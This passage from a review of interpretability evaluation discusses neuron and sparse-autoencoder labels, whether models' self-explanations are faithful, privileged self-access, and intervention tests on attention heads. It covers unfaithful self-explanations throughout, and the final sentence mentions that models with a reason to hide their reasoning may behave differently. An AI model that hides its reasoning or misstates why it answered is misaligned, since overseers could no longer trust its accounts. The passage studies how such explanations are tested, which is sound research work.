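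The experiments covered labels about numbers, verbs, times and places, which together make up about 27% of OpenAI's labels. For each concept, the researchers selected neurons in three ways: by the scores of the relevant labels, at random, and by how closely the neurons' activity followed the relevant words in the test sentences. On most tasks, exchanging the neurons with the highest-scoring labels had about as much effect as exchanging random ones. Selecting by label score worked better for numbers, but still much worse than selecting by activity. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect, so the network did contain neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels were a poor way to find them.

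Some of the labels may still be true. The researchers found no task where changing a single neuron altered the answer, so a neuron could carry information about years without having much effect by itself. But anyone who used the labels to decide which neurons to edit would have done about as well by picking neurons at random.

Paulo and colleagues scored explanations of how changing a sparse autoencoder feature's activation affects the model's output. Features in later layers had more explainable effects, while the effects of random directions were hard to describe even in late layers. These scores had little correlation with fuzzing scores in the early layers, where few features had explainable effects, or in layer 41, near the output. An explanation that predicts when a feature is active can therefore be a poor guide to how the feature affects the output.

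### High scores for untrained networks

If a high score showed that a label had identified something a model had learned, labels for an untrained model should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the trained models, the same models before training, and versions whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and tested labels for 100 features from each autoencoder.

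In many settings, the fuzzing scores were similar for trained and random networks. The gap narrowed as the models grew.

The reason seems to be that even a random network can preserve information about which word it received. Each word enters the network as a fixed list of numbers, and random calculations turn it into another list that remains recognisable, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. When the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random list, fuzzing scores fell to near chance. Clues in the format of the test are therefore unlikely to have produced the high scores, since they should have raised scores in this control too.

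One feature from an untrained model responded to the word "papers". Its label described written documents, such as academic papers and court documents, although one of the feature's strongest activations was on "abrasive papers". The label probably predicts the feature's activity well, because someone reading it will expect the feature to respond to "papers", but an untrained network has not learned what a document is.

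Other labels for random networks may be accurate. If a feature responds only to "small", a label that says so is correct even if the network was never trained. It would be a mistake, though, to treat a high score for such a label as evidence of learning. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely a feature's activity spreads over different words. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many words but still had labels that scored well. In random networks, features mostly kept responding to just one or a few words.

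Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the target model trained and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines how active each feature is, and its decoder gives each feature a direction for rebuilding the model's activations. In one version, the decoder's directions had to stay close to their random starting points. Labels for this version scored 0.87 in a test similar to detection, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder.

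This comparison is weaker evidence against labels than it sounds. A label describes when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and the researchers let the encoder learn. The decoder's directions could also change somewhat, as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction within this limit could still have a similarity of 0.6 with something useful at a right angle to its starting point. The version with a frozen random encoder is a better test of the labels, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

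Korznikov and colleagues have stronger evidence from artificial data, where they knew the true features. Three of four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features that generated it. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a model's activations fairly well using the wrong features. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

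### Explanations borrowed from other models

Mayne and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that any sensible explanation would help. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the original question. To keep explanation quality similar, they used only the top three models from each family. The simulators came from outside both families.

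| Target's family | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's | Difference | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points | 92% |

(Three of the differences don't quite match the other columns because of rounding.) The targets' own explanations did better in all five families, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero, but the advantage is small. GPT-5.2's baseline in the main study left 27.5 percentage points of accuracy to gain, and 4.3% of that is about 1.2 points, or about one extra correct prediction in 85.

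One reading is that most of the gain requires no self-knowledge. An explanation from any competent model may tell the simulator which features usually matter in a diagnosis, or make it less likely to expect the answer to change. If so, most of the headline NSG is not evidence that models know why they gave their answers.

The models may instead use similar criteria. If Claude and GPT-5.2 both give a lot of weight to chest pain, Claude's honest explanation of its own diagnosis will also explain GPT-5.2's fairly accurately. The researchers made this more likely by choosing models that had given the same answer. Another model's explanation could then be nearly as useful for prediction as the target's own, even if every model described itself faithfully.

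Both readings are probably partly right, and we can't tell from the averages which matters more. A better test would use pairs of cases where the two models agree on the first but not the second. If a borrowed explanation describes the other model's criteria, it should often mislead the simulator about the target on the second case. If it only provides general knowledge, it should work about as well as the target's own explanation.

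The small remaining advantage also has several possible causes. Some models may benefit from having seen their own reasoning before they explained the answer, but this can't account for the advantage of the Gemma models, which don't produce such reasoning. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models may be able to introspect, that is, to observe something about how they reached an answer. They acknowledge the simpler possibility that models learn facts about their own behaviour during training.

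### Is the advantage privileged access?

Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that an outsider couldn't get from the target's inputs and outputs. This goes beyond what they tested, because the other models were explaining their own answers and had not studied the target's behaviour. An outsider that had seen thousands of the target's answers might have done just as well.

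Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own behaviour, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen. If Qwen had privileged access to information about itself, it should have made better predictions than Llama after the same training. The researchers also ran the experiment with the roles reversed. In both cases, the outside model predicted the target model's behaviour as well as the target did, on about 1,400 to 1,500 new claims about each target.

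Earlier results from this kind of comparison are mixed. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) introduced the comparison and argues that language models can learn about themselves by introspection. But according to Karvonen and colleagues, Binder and colleagues found no privileged access when they tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B with planted hints. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did find privileged access in tests with hints, using the same two models as Karvonen and colleagues.

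Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their result differs from Li's. The effect may be fragile. Or, because CHIVE covers a wide range of behaviours, both models may still have been learning how the target usually behaves, and any advantage from self-knowledge might appear only after more training. Their experiment tested yes-or-no predictions, while Mayne and colleagues tested written explanations, so the two results don't directly conflict.

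The evidence doesn't yet justify the firmer position of Herrewijnen and colleagues, that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. Faithfulness also doesn't depend on privileged access. A close friend may work out why someone always arrives late by noticing a pattern, and the person could reach the same true explanation that way too. If models lack privileged access, their explanations may still be correct, but an outsider with enough examples could have written them.

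### When a faithful explanation fails to help

A poor prediction score doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because the model's output may be partly random. Suppose a model approves a borderline application 80% of the time. The best prediction is "approve", which will be wrong one time in five even if the simulator knows everything about the model except how each run will turn out.

Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness by running two targets many times on each related question. They then imagined a perfect simulator that always predicts the target's most common answer.

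| Target | Measured NSG | Highest possible NSG | Share of the shortfall due to randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% | 14% |

The last column compares the measured score with a perfect 100%. Qwen falls 64.4 points short, and randomness accounts for 22.2 of those points. The researchers conclude that most of the unfaithfulness they measured has some other source. They are right that randomness doesn't explain most of the shortfall, but some of the rest may not be unfaithfulness. The imaginary simulator has the target's usual answer to every question, and no explanation of a single case could provide that much information.

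Language models can also respond to details that nobody would think to explain. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change a model's answer. An explanation may correctly describe how the model answered one question and still lead to a wrong prediction about a second, because the model handled the second differently. Asking for an explanation may also change how a model decides.

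A true explanation may fail to improve predictions because the simulator misinterprets it or lacks the knowledge to apply it. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their simulators were not the most capable models available, and that better ones might benefit more from the explanations. A better simulator might also need them less. For example, if the loan model truthfully explained that it refuses people who are bankrupt, this would not help a simulator that already predicted those refusals.

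Researchers can check for some of these problems before they blame the explanation. They can run the target repeatedly, and test the simulator with explanations they know to be true, as Mills and colleagues did with their formula.

### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Given these difficulties, Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also judge self-explanations by their actionability, meaning whether they help people make better decisions and act on them. For example, a model could give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and let the doctor decide. Researchers could then measure whether doctors who read this evidence make fewer mistakes.

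They describe usefulness as "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it", and warn that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The warning fits awkwardly with their suggestion that people treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as accounts of how the model reasoned. A doctor can check an argument about a patient against the patient's records, so the argument may be useful even if it played no part in the model's own diagnosis.

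An explanation of the model itself is different because the person reading it usually can't check it. Suppose the loan model refuses an applicant, and the stated reason is low income. The applicant finds a better-paid job, applies again from the same address, and is refused again. The rationale predicts 95% of ordinary decisions, but it fails this applicant because the model's decision depends on their postcode, which hasn't changed. It could also falsely reassure a regulator looking for discrimination by neighbourhood.

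A high score on ordinary cases is therefore enough for predicting similar cases. A bank could safely use the income rationale to estimate how many of next month's applications the model will approve, as long as the applicants are similar. But the score isn't enough for someone who wants to change a decision or the model, because they need to know what the decision depends on.

### Testing explanations by intervention

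The most direct way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to change the supposed cause. For the loan model, this could simply mean editing the postcode on an application and leaving the income unchanged. To test a claim about a model's internal workings, researchers have to change something inside the model, as Huang and colleagues did.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. In one task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had described some heads as "name movers", which copy the right name to the end of the sentence. An AI system wrote its own descriptions of the heads and grouped the heads by role.

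If two heads have the same role, exchanging their parameters should make little difference to the model's output. Haklay and colleagues made these swaps for every pair of heads and measured how much the model's predictions for the next word changed. In a good grouping, swaps within a group change the output less than swaps between groups. They summarised this with a score from −1 to 1:

| Source of the groups | Average score across five tasks |
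|---|---|
| Random groups | −0.28 to −0.18 |
| Human experts | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| The AI system | −0.13 to 0.07 |

The system did better than chance but worse than the experts on most tasks. In four of the five tasks, higher-scoring groupings tended to agree more with the experts' groupings.

The method doesn't need published answers to compare against, which is an advantage because they aren't always reliable. One head in Pythia-160M had a published description as a "previous-token head", but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the AI system, had also memorised at least one of the published analyses. However, the swap test only checks which heads belong together. If the system described every name mover as a head that counts commas, the groups and the score would stay the same. Haklay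 and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

Intervention tests can also be too easy to pass. In one used by Korznikov and colleagues, features from "Tokyo" replace those from "Paris", and the model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Their fully trained autoencoder scored 0.72, and the one with directions close to random scored 0.73. One with a completely frozen decoder still scored around 0.6. The test learns which of more than 70,000 features to exchange, so it can probably find a combination that works even if the individual features don't correspond to anything in the model.

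A convincing intervention test therefore needs a random baseline, just as a prediction test does. It also needs access to the model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for the leading closed models. They can often intervene on those models only by changing the input.

### What a correct prediction supports

A good prediction score is evidence about how a model behaves on inputs like the ones in the test. For the loan model, it is evidence that someone who believes "it approves people with high incomes" will correctly predict about 95% of its decisions on ordinary applications, but not that a higher income would get an applicant approved.

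Researchers can strengthen the claim by adding cases where competing explanations make different predictions. If "postcode" still predicts the decisions when income and postcode would lead to different ones, "income" is no longer a plausible alternative. But this only rules out the alternatives that researchers thought to test. The claim is also about an average, and Mayne and colleagues caution that NSG may not give enough assurance where a single failure could be serious. They also caution that models with a reason to hide their reasoning may behave differently from the ones they tested.
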